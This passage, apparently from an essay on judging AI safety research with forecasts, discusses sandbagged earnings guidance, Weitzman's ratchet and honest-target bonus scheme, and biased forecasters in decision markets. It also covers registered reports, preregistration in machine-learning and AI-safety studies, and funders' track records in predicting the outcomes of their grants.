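The gap between 66 and 54 per cent could just mean that managers sell after good quarters. That is a weaker explanation for the gap between 27 and 21 per cent, because all of these companies earned less than analysts had first expected. Companies with selling insiders also tended to be larger, more profitable and faster growing. Richardson and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for other motives that Dawn Matsumoto had identified in a 2002 study of earnings guidance, such as a high risk of lawsuits in the company's industry. After this adjustment, the odds that earnings would meet or beat a forecast were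 still about 1.4 times as high when insiders went on to sell.

This is good but indirect evidence that incentives matter. The researchers could not observe what managers intended or what they said to analysts. Some forecasts must also have fallen simply because analysts learned more as the quarter went on.

Investors reward companies for beating a lowered forecast. *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (Bartov, Givoly and Hayn, 1999) studied about 75,000 firm-quarters from 1983 to 1997 and compared companies that had done equally well against the first forecast of the quarter. For example, suppose analysts first expect two companies to earn 50 cents a share, and both earn 45. If analysts have since cut their forecast to 44 for one company and 47 for the other, the first has beaten its last forecast and the second has missed it. On average, shares in companies that met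 or beat the last forecast returned almost 3 per cent more over the quarter than shares in comparable companies that missed it. The premium was only slightly smaller when managers appeared to have influenced the forecasts or the accounts.

Rees and Twedt (2010), in *The stock price effects from downward earnings guidance versus beating analysts' forecasts*, point out that the share price drops when managers lower expectations, which could cancel the later gain. Bartov and colleagues' figure should already include any such drop, because they measured returns over the same period as the change from the first forecast to the final result.

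Investors may have good reason to pay the premium. Companies that beat their last forecast went on to perform better, and Bartov and colleagues found no sign over the next three years that investors had overreacted. So beating even a lowered target can be some evidence of future performance. The problem for a funder is that companies still get the reward when someone has probably lowered the target on purpose.

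### Why analysts go along with it

Analysts have reputations for accuracy to protect, but they may accept a number that is too low partly because they depend on managers for information. Richardson and colleagues cite business press reports of managers shunning analysts who had published unfavourable forecasts. Many analysts' employers also wanted investment banking work from the companies the analysts covered. Ten large brokerages agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement with American regulators over allegations that such work had compromised their analysts' objectivity.

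Analysts can also tell clients good news without raising the earnings forecast. An article from Washington University in St. Louis describes research in which analysts put good news in the text of their reports and in their share price targets, while leaving the earnings forecast low enough for managers to beat. Clients read the whole report, but people who see only the forecast get a skewed picture.

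AI safety researchers could end up in a similar position. Someone who relies on a laboratory for access to its models, or hopes to work there, has a reason to help its next paper. Under the paper score, a low forecast helps the paper, so this person could publicly forecast 20 per cent while privately telling friends that the result is almost certain.

Asking laboratories to say nothing about forthcoming work would reduce their influence, but silence can also be informative. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied 96 companies that publicly stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. Their share prices fell by an average of 4.8 per cent in the three days around the announcement, and the fall was associated with poor performance afterwards. Investors apparently took the decision as a bad sign, with some reason. A funder who wants silence should therefore ask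 every team for it, so that no team reveals anything by agreeing.

### Where laboratories differ from companies

Analysts' forecasts can drift down to a level the company can beat because analysts keep revising them until the announcement. A funder can close the forecasts early, ideally before the team has any results to hint at. But early forecasts are less informed and usually too optimistic, so the funder would have to correct them using the results of earlier questions. Teams would also learn to start playing down their expected results sooner.

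In other ways, a laboratory has more control over expectations than a company does. A listed company has to publish its accounts every quarter under rules set by others, and its history gives analysts a good idea of what to expect, whereas a laboratory can choose when to publish and what to leave out. Large companies also attract many analysts, some of whom have never met the managers. Only a handful of people may be able to forecast the results of a paper on sparse autoencoders, and most of them will know somebody on the team.

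Safety teams currently have much less at stake than the managers in Richardson and colleagues' sample, who could make or lose large sums within days. No major funder is known to pay safety teams by their score against forecasts. The earnings studies suggest what would happen if one began to do so, but they are not evidence that safety researchers already talk down their results. Most current complaints are that laboratories claim too much.

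### When good results raise next year's target

A team that exceeds expectations this year will face higher ones next year. The economist Martin Weitzman discusses this "ratchet principle" in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Soviet planners gave each enterprise a production target and a bonus for exceeding it, then used its performance as a starting point for the next target, so managers held back output.

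This can badly distort a record, as an extreme example shows. Suppose forecasters expect three results from each of two teams in the first year, and in each later year expect as many results as that team produced the year before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady team's results | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Steady team's score | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
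| Late team's results | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Late team's score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

The steady team does seven more things and gets a lower score. When the scores are added up, everything between the start and the end cancels:

total score = last year's results − first year's expectation

Real forecasters would adjust more gradually, but they would have to adjust, because ignoring a team's past results would make their forecasts inaccurate. Casper's two lists show a mild form of this adjustment. The October list left out the three things Anthropic had shown in May, which was sensible because nobody needed a second demonstration of them, but a team paid by the score would still have noticed that its successes no longer earned anything.

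One remedy is to collect forecasts for all five years at the start and never update them. If forecasters had expected three results in every year, the steady team would have scored +10 and the late team +3. In the Soviet reform that Weitzman analysed, planners were similarly meant to fix the terms at the start of a five-year plan. He thought this made the problem much less acute but didn't remove it, since managers still had to think about the next plan. In AI safety, five-year forecasts would also go out of date quickly, and a team's score would partly reflect how fast the whole field had moved.

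### A bonus for honest targets

The reform, which began in 1971, also dealt with the simpler problem of managers who talk their targets down. It let each enterprise choose its own target and made the bonus depend on both the target and the output. Leaving out a fixed sum that doesn't affect the choice, an enterprise with target t and output y received

bonus = bt + a(y − t) if it met the target
bonus = bt − c(t − y) if it fell short

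where a is less than b and b is less than c. Each promised unit earns b. A unit beyond the promise earns only a, so it is a waste to promise too little. A missing unit costs c, which is more than the enterprise gained by promising it.

Take a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, and suppose the manager knows that output will be 10.

| Target | Payment for the target | Adjustment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
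| 8 | 4.0 | +0.6 for two extra units | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | None | 5.0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | −1.6 for two missing units | 4.4 |

The manager earns the most by setting an honest target. The bonus can be rewritten as b times the output, minus b − a for each unit promised too few or c − b for each unit promised too many. The manager therefore gets the full rate for every unit produced and loses money only by misjudging the total. By contrast, a team paid by results minus expectations gains a full point for every point it can take off the target.

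Managers rarely know their output in advance. Suppose a manager considers raising the target by one small unit. If output turns out to be higher than the target, the enterprise gains b − a on that unit, and if output turns out to be lower, it loses c − b. The manager should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss. With m as the probability of missing the target, that happens when

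(1 − m)(b − a) = m(c − b)

which gives

m = (b − a) / (c − a) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

A manager who thinks output is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 should therefore choose a target of 9. A planner who knows the three rates can infer that the manager sees a 40 per cent chance of missing the target. If a were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the target would be the manager's median forecast, and the manager would see an even chance of missing it.

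Weitzman recommended setting b by the value of a promised unit, a by the value of an unexpected one and c by the damage a shortfall causes. In a planned economy, an unexpected tonne of steel may be almost useless, while a missing tonne can stop several factories. Research is often different, because if nobody is waiting for a result, a surprise discovery may be worth nearly as much as a promised one. In that case a should be close to b. With a = 0.45 and the other rates unchanged, the best target is one that the team will miss about one time in seven. Promises matter more if, for instance, a laboratory needs a monitoring tool to be ready before it releases a new model.

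To use the scheme in research, a funder would have to count output, and the obvious counts create bad incentives. Counting papers rewards teams for splitting them, and counting wins over baselines rewards teams for finding weak baselines. Weitzman noted that an enterprise may make up a shortfall with extra effort if this costs less than the penalty. This is a benefit in a factory, because planners can rely on the target. But if a research team can produce another countable "success" at a cost below b, for instance by trying variations of an experiment until one looks good, it should promise as many successes as the funder will allow, since each one earns more than it costs.

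A better unit would be one that the team can't manufacture. An independent group could hide 20 faults in a set of models, and the team could promise to find a certain number of them with its interpretability tool. Costs are also fairly easy to count. Weitzman suggested using the scheme when the American government hires a company to build a pilot nuclear reactor, which it does largely to learn what such reactors cost. The company usually has a reason to misstate the cost at first, and the scheme would encourage it to give its best estimate. Under the same scheme, a safety team could estimate the computing power that a large experiment will need.

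Even with a good unit, cautious teams will set lower targets than the formula implies, because they dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain. The funder must also resist changing the rates after a team has done well. Weitzman called the reform "a clever innovation" in theory but said it would have to be in use for longer before it could be judged.

### Forecasters with something to gain

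Forecasters respond to incentives too, and those with inside information can make a surprising result look expected. Suppose outsiders give a result a 20 per cent chance, and then a friend of the team who has seen a draft pushes the forecast up to 95 per cent. The forecast is now much more accurate, but the paper scores 0.05 points for the result instead of 0.80. A funder who wants to know what the paper will report should welcome insiders, but one who wants to measure what outsiders expected has to exclude them, or at least record their forecasts separately. Paying for accuracy makes this harder, because people who have seen the results can earn the money most easily.

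Others may want a rival agenda to look bad. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about nothing except their score, and small lies cost very little. If a critic believes each of ten results has a 30 per cent chance but says 40 per cent, the paper's expected score falls by a full point. The critic's expected Brier score gets worse by only

(0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01

Ten questions are too few for anyone to detect such a small difference. A friend of the laboratory could forecast 20 per cent and raise the paper's score by a point for the same penalty.

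Larger payments for accuracy help. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a paper on scoring rules for decision makers, notes that a logarithmic scoring rule remains proper when multiplied by any positive constant, and the same is true of Brier's rule. Suppose a funder fines forecasters k dollars times their squared error, and a critic would pay v dollars to move a forecast from zero to 100 per cent. The critic does best by exaggerating by

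v / 2k

If v is $200 and k is $1,000, the critic will add 10 percentage points. Doubling k reduces this to 5 points, but no finite payment eliminates it. The funder can also average forecasts from people with opposing interests, though this works only if the two sides are about equal in size and equally keen to win.

### When forecasts decide which research happens

Even a forecaster with no grudge may have a reason to lie if the forecasts determine what gets funded, because nobody can score a forecast about research that never takes place.

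*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers. A group of experts currently gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. The manager will hire whoever has the better forecast and pay experts for improving that person's forecast. One expert believes the true chances are 70 and 80 per cent. If this expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert did not improve, and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn more by pretending that B's chance is below 70 per cent. The manager then hires A, nobody finds out how B would have done, and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

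A funder who used forecasts to choose between two safety agendas would tempt forecasters to lie in the same way. The expert in the example doesn't care who gets the job, and lies only because the payment depends on the choice.

The record of forecasts would also become misleading even if everyone were honest. Suppose ten agendas each have a 40 per cent chance of success, and forecasts for them range from 30 to 50 per cent, with errors that cancel out. A funder who supports the three agendas with the highest forecasts will later find that those forecasts were too high. The forecasts that were too low never get tested, because those agendas get no money. The funder might conclude that forecasters are too optimistic, even though their forecasts are unbiased on average.

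Othman and Sandholm formalised the incentive problem in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that a single expert can have an incentive to identify the option the decision maker would like best. When several experts revise a shared forecast and the decision maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for each of them. A later paper, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), extends the analysis of single forecasters and shows that a rule can reward a forecaster both for guiding the decision maker to the right choice and for describing the chosen option accurately. But if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option, no proper rule can strictly reward accurate forecasts about the rejected ones.

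A funder could rely on one forecaster to pick an agenda, but would lose the accuracy that comes from averaging several people's forecasts. The funder would also have no reason to trust the forecaster's predictions for the rejected agendas.

### Funding some research at random

Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasting by a group requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability of the choice that was made. Suppose a funder gives the better-looking of two agendas a 95 per cent chance of funding and the other a 5 per cent chance. If the unlikely agenda wins the draw, the funder multiplies the scores for its forecasts by 20, and if the likely one wins, by about 1.05. For an agenda with a probability d of being funded, a forecaster's expected score is

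d × (score / d) = score

The probability cancels, so a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment gains nothing by changing which agenda the funder picks. Forecasts of both agendas count equally toward that payment, as if the funder were certain to support both.

One drawback for the funder is that the worse agenda sometimes gets the money. If the better agenda would produce ten useful results and the other four, a 5 per cent chance of picking the wrong one loses 0.3 useful results on average. That seems a modest loss in exchange for honest forecasts. When an agenda the forecasters disliked does get funded, its results also show whether they were too pessimistic about it.

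The other drawback is that payments to forecasters can become very large. If forecasters could earn at most $1,000 in total before the multiplication, the funder must be able to pay $20,000 if an agenda with a 5 per cent chance wins, or $100,000 if one with a 1 per cent chance wins. A funder with a fixed budget can use it to calculate the minimum chance that each option must have.

This gets much worse with many options. Suppose a funder wants to choose one of the roughly 70 safety agendas listed in the 2025 survey of the field. If each agenda gets at least a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, the best-looking one can get no more than 31 per cent. If the funder instead gives the best-looking agenda a 95 per cent chance and divides the rest equally, each of the others gets about 0.07 per cent, and the multiplier is 1,380. The method is therefore practical only for choosing between a few options.

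Forecasters must also believe that the funder will support whichever agenda is drawn. Chen and colleagues themselves doubted that a manager would deliberately hire the slower developer, calling this "simply not credible behavior". A funder who draws the agenda that everyone expects to fail will come under pressure to draw again. Holding the draw in public and committing the money beforehand would help. Funders may also find it easier than managers to justify a gamble, since an unpromising project might at least teach them something.

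Forecasters would probably find the scaled scores confusing, and Chen and colleagues wanted a simpler format for trading contracts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed one in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. Traders can expect the same average payoff as under the scoring rules, although individual payoffs may differ. None of these designs removes the motives of someone who wants a particular agenda to win, and Chen and colleagues assumed that forecasters had no such preference. Their guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time, so a person who forecasts repeatedly might mislead others early on and profit by correcting them later.

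*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) offers a way to avoid the lottery. The decision maker asks experts to forecast a proxy, a noisy sign of how well each option would do, and then picks the option that looks best. This works only if the decision maker can observe the proxy for the rejected options too. A research funder might pay for a two-week pilot of every shortlisted agenda, ask forecasters to predict the results, and use the forecasts to choose which agenda gets the large grant. Every forecast, including those for the rejected agendas, would then be scored against the pilot results.

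The scheme depends on how closely the pilots resemble the work that matters. Two weeks may be enough to compare a sparse autoencoder with logistic regression at detecting harmful requests, but not to find out whether an agenda will eventually lead to a way of detecting a model that hides its goals. Teams will also put their best people on the pilot.

A funder can do without a lottery or a proxy when somebody else pays for the research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind finance their own interpretability teams, so an outside funder's decision usually doesn't determine whether their next papers appear, and forecasts about those papers can be scored either way. The problem is greatest for small independent groups that would close without the grant, which are also the groups outsiders know least about.

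## Commitments by researchers and funders: registered reports and grant forecasts

Even accurate outside forecasts don't stop a team from dropping an experiment that goes badly. Researchers can give up some of that freedom by committing to a plan before they know the results. Funders can also commit themselves by writing down what they expect from a grant when they approve it.

### How a registered report works

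Reviewers of an ordinary paper see the question, methods and results together. A registered report splits the review into two stages. According to *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022), researchers submit their question and proposed methods before they have observed any outcomes, and reviewers judge whether the question matters and the methods are good enough to answer it. If the plan passes, the journal accepts the paper in principle. The team then runs the study and submits the full paper for a second review. Reviewers can object if the team departed from its plan without good reason or drew conclusions that the data don't support, but they can't reject the paper because its result is null or uninteresting.

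Plain preregistration requires less than a registered report. A team posts a dated plan on a public website before collecting data, but usually nobody reviews the plan, and no journal has promised to publish the results.

| | Preregistration | Registered report | Outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes a commitment? | The team | The team and the journal | The forecaster |
| Does anyone review the methods before the study? | Not usually | Yes | No |
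| Will readers see a null result? | Only if the team writes it up and finds somewhere to publish it | Yes, if the team finishes the study | Only if the team chooses to publish it |
| Does it record what informed people expected? | No | No | Yes |

A registered hypothesis is not a forecast, because a team can register the hypothesis that its tool will beat a baseline while privately giving it a 20 per cent chance. The plan also won't show what anyone else thought. Even in the Cogitate study of consciousness, where supporters of two rival theories registered their predictions together, the predictions represented those theories and not the field at large.

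### What happens to the success rate

In psychology, results support hypotheses much less often in registered reports than in ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Considering only the first hypothesis in each paper, they found that the results supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

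Researchers choose which format to use, so the registered reports and the ordinary papers may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Someone who doubts a famous finding might replicate it in a registered report and test safer ideas in ordinary papers. But safer ideas can hardly explain the 96 per cent rate of support in the ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in them had been true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect would have supported only 80 per cent of them.

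Selective publication alone could explain the gap only if it were extreme. If ordinary studies also succeeded 44 per cent of the time and journals published every success, about 54 of every 56 failures would have to go unpublished for 96 per cent of published papers to be successes. Some of the gap probably comes from researchers adjusting an analysis until it gives the result they wanted. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly contribute to the lower rate in registered reports.

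A funder should therefore be careful when comparing success rates. A safety team that switched to registered reports would probably report fewer successes, though its research might be no worse than before.

Reviewers also rate registered reports more highly. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers each review a pair of papers, drawn from 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparison papers. According to The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021), the registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria, and their advantage was largest in the rigour of the methods and analysis. The criteria included novelty and creativity, so the study found no sign that the format made papers less original.

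This study was observational and had the same selection problem. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports, and their ordinary papers might have been just as rigorous. In 2022, Nosek and others proposed a randomised trial of the format, which would be a much better test.

### Forecasts of three registered reports

Once a study has acceptance in principle, forecasters know exactly which experiment the team will run and can expect to see the result whatever it is. They therefore have to predict only how a comparison will turn out, not whether the team will report it. If they forecast before the data come in, nobody on the team can leak or hint at the result.

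DellaVigna and colleagues used this arrangement in their 2020 pilot. The *Journal of Development Economics* had accepted all three experiments in principle, judging them on rigour, feasibility and importance. Besides the home visits in Mozambique, the experiments tested a programme in Rwanda that trained teachers of an entrepreneurship course, and one in Burkina Faso that gave poor households cash alone, cash and assets, or cash, assets and help with nutrition. Each team checked the description of its study, and forecasters could also read the registered report.

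The pilot randomly varied four features of the survey:

- whether an example shown beforehand used an effect of 0.1 or 0.3 standard deviations
- whether people answered in standard deviations or in ordinary units, such as the percentage of students who dropped out
- whether they typed a number or moved a slider
- how wide the slider's range was.

Only the slider's range detectably changed the average forecast. Just one person chose the narrow slider's maximum, so it had not simply cut off high answers. People may have taken the range as a hint about which effects were plausible. DellaVigna and colleagues recommend using the same range for all studies whose forecasts will be compared.

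They also suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a similar project. On the Mozambique question, 73 people gave forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.18. The uncertainty in their average, its standard error, was

0.18 / √73 ≈ 0.02

With 20 forecasters it would have been about 0.04, which is precise enough for most purposes. The wider slider raised the average across all questions by 0.09, more than twice as much.

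Unlike the journal's promise to publish, the forecasts showed which results would be surprising. People expected the Rwandan programme to have almost no effect on dropout (0.02 standard deviations) but a fairly large one on test scores (0.29). If the experiment found no effect on either, the journal would publish both results, but only the test score result would be a surprise.

An AI safety team could do the same when it compares sparse autoencoders with logistic regression at detecting harmful requests. Reviewers would check that both methods get the same training examples, about 20 researchers would forecast the difference in performance, and the team would then run the comparison. An unexpected null result can make readers suspect a flawed study, as economists' reactions to null results showed. Having reviewers approve the test before anyone knows the result can partly address that suspicion.

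### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. *The pre-registration experiment*, the proposal for a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, argued that researchers are rewarded for beating the best previous score and tend to leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. For a second workshop in 2021, described in *The pre-registration workshop*, researchers submitted a plan with no experimental results, so reviewers had to judge the argument and the design.

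Both workshops published proceedings, including papers on choosing which examples to label first and benchmarking reinforcement learning in real time. But *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues still don't require preregistration. It argues that they should, while acknowledging that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras preregistered the paper's own study, which tested whether models' scores on safety tests change when they work inside a "scaffold", software that might give a model tools, have a second copy criticise its answer, or split a question between several copies. The main analysis covered 60,112 responses from six models.

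In the plan, Gringras set a margin of 2 percentage points within which a scaffold's average effect would count as negligible. Tools and critics each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Splitting up the question lowered it by 7.3 points. Without the margin, a researcher who wanted an alarming headline could have presented all three scaffolds as harmful.

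The plan also contained a mistake. The questions Gringras registered as a test of sycophancy were factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. In a registered report, unlike a plain preregistration, reviewers would have read the questions before the study and might have caught the mistake. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras reused some questions from the main study despite planning to use fresh ones, and did not run the registered statistical tests. Readers can find these departures because the plan is public and the paper reports them.

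Preregistered studies still need independent checks. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, to build much of the evaluation software, and asks another team to repeat the study with software built using a different model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends making such checks the default and rewarding researchers at least as much for verifying a safety result as for discovering it.

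A project outside AI safety shows how many negative results a published record can leave out. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) had an AI agent test whether ideas from solid-state physics could help compress language models. Lu committed the predictions to a public, dated file before the agent collected pilot data, and kept a catalogue from which nobody may remove a failed study. Of the 18 studies concluded, 17 were negative. Preregistration alone would not have revealed this, because a researcher can register 18 plans and write up only the one that works.

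Registration also did not ensure that the measurements were sound. One of Lu's registered checks passed at first, with a correlation of 0.52, but on average 84 per cent of the text positions behind one of the measurements turned out to be filler. With the filler removed, the correlation fell to 0.05.

### Unplanned discoveries and fast-changing models

Some of the best findings about AI, such as emergent misalignment, were unplanned, and critics worry that preregistration would discourage such discoveries. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that researchers can still explore freely if they label the work as exploratory and test what they find in a separate, registered study. After discovering emergent misalignment, for example, Betley's team could have registered what it expected to happen when it removed the security flaws from the training code.

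That answer works well for a single finding but less well for a young agenda that is nearly all exploration. If a funder counts only registered tests, such an agenda may appear for years to have achieved nothing. Plans with several stages help a little. In Vaccaro's example, researchers commit to giving a model more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20 per cent, and to using harder questions if it is above 90 per cent.

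Experiments on language models may be worth registering even when they are cheap, because low costs let a researcher try hundreds of versions and report only one. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a number one has just seen. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on details such as the model and the wording. Vaccaro also quotes three economists who doubt the value of registration when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, writing that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again, but rerunning the published version would not reveal the unreported ones.

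A researcher could also try all 2,430 versions, then preregister the one that worked as if they hadn't run it yet. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their earlier attempts, which makes cheating riskier but still relies on honesty.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a solution that relies much less on honesty in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their experiment on existing models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released. They can't tune the experiment to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. This also answers the complaint that models change faster than reviewers can work. For the models considered in the paper, the median wait would have been 10.3 days, much less than a typical journal review.

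They tested this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged on which day they had eaten fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 set-ups for each task and counted a "hack" whenever one produced a false effect of at least 3 percentage points. These hacks failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In the researchers' own preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed to carry over.

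Much of the protection on the food task probably comes from measuring again rather than from changing the model, and fresh diaries might have provided it too. The task had 100 pairs of days, so a false effect meant choosing the second day at least 53 times. Chance alone would produce that about 31 per cent of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat about 69 per cent of the time even if the new model were no harder to hack. The actual failure rate was 73 per cent.

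The method suits studies of how models behave better than studies of how they work internally. To repeat an interpretability experiment on a new model, a team needs access to the model's internal activity and may have to train a new sparse autoencoder. Anthropic can do this with its own next model, but outsiders would have to wait for a new model with publicly released weights.

A laboratory that publishes on its own website could make a commitment without a journal by posting its plan, asking two named outsiders to review it within two weeks, and promising to publish the result. For an independent group, a funder could take the journal's place by promising to pay for the finished study regardless of the result. Vaccaro suggests that agencies consider making preregistration a condition of funding.

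### How well one funder predicted its own grants

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts about its decisions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions with a probability and a deadline. One prediction was a 70 per cent chance that a British grantee would have staff in at least two other European countries by January 2018. The person who made a prediction usually marks it true or false later, often when deciding whether to renew the grant.

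Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to score.

| What had happened to the 1,345 predictions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked true | 382 | 28% |
| Marked false | 361 | 27% |
| Marked "not assessed" | 115 | 9% |
| Overdue for scoring | 487 | 36% |

The 743 predictions marked true or false had an average Brier score of 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. They were reasonably well calibrated, except that events given a chance above 90 per cent, of which there were just eight, happened only slightly more than half the time.

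It may seem odd that well-calibrated forecasts should score so close to 0.25. The Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty
0.217 ≈ 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall rate at which the predicted events happened, which was close to 50 per cent. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, out of a maximum of 0.25 here, which implies a calibration error of only about 0.004. Staff forecasts were therefore well calibrated but did little to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto says staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and doubts whether better resolution would be worth the extra time.

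The 487 overdue predictions could change this result. If they had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined score would be 0.25, no better than answering 50 per cent to every question. Nothing suggests that they were that inaccurate, but Prieto warns that the scored predictions may not be representative. Staff may also have chosen easy events to predict, or scored ambiguous outcomes in their own favour.

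GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities, had similar trouble resolving its forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that 198 of the 660 forecasts it made from 2021 to 2023 had resolved. Staff were slightly too optimistic about likely events and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. They and their grantees also often expected work to finish sooner than it did. In January 2022, for example, staff gave a 60 per cent chance that by April 2023 their best estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level. They hadn't updated the estimate by then because they didn't have enough new data.

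Both organisations have continued the practice. GiveWell planned to review its forecasts every year, and Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still predict the outcomes of grants, although it closed its separate fund for forecasting projects in March 2026. Prieto's figures don't show how well staff predicted the outcomes of AI safety grants in particular, so they can't be used to judge whether those grants went better or worse than expected.

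### Questions that only a funder can ask

A funder can make answering a forecast question a condition of the grant, whereas an outside forecaster has to wait for the paper and hope that it contains an answer. The funder can require the team to run a baseline comparison and report the result either way, because a reported loss to the baseline is stronger evidence about an agenda than a missing comparison.

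Funders can also ask for forecasts of things that never appear in papers. Open Philanthropy's staff predicted whether grantees would hire analysts within three months and whether a project would find about 100 groups to support. Failing to hire anyone is weak evidence about whether an agenda's central idea is right, but it may explain why the team has no results. A funder who knows the reason is less likely to abandon a good idea because of a staffing problem.

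Another of their predictions gave a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. This kind of question can give credit for a discovery that nobody listed in advance, and the main weakness of Casper's ten items was that they could not. The answer depends on the expert's judgement, so the funder should name the expert when making the forecast and withhold the probability until the expert has given a verdict.

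Funders can too easily influence the answers to some forecasting questions. Staff gave one grant an 80 per cent chance that they would want to renew it, but the people who make such a prediction may also have a say in the renewal. Someone who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound confident about it, while a team that sets its own milestones has a reason to aim low. It would be better for a colleague who doesn't work on the grant to choose the questions, and for a third person to score the forecasts.

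Funders can publish some of these forecasts. GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, and in 2024 it began posting some of them on Metaculus. Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for useful public comments. A safety funder could do the same and also ask the grantee for a forecast. If the funder expected a tool to beat its baseline and outsiders didn't, a loss would be a reason to question how the funder chooses grants. A loss would be a stronger reason to question the agenda if everyone, including the team, had expected a win. To avoid a backlog like Open Philanthropy's, the funder could hold back the last payment until the team has reported the comparison and somebody has scored the forecasts.
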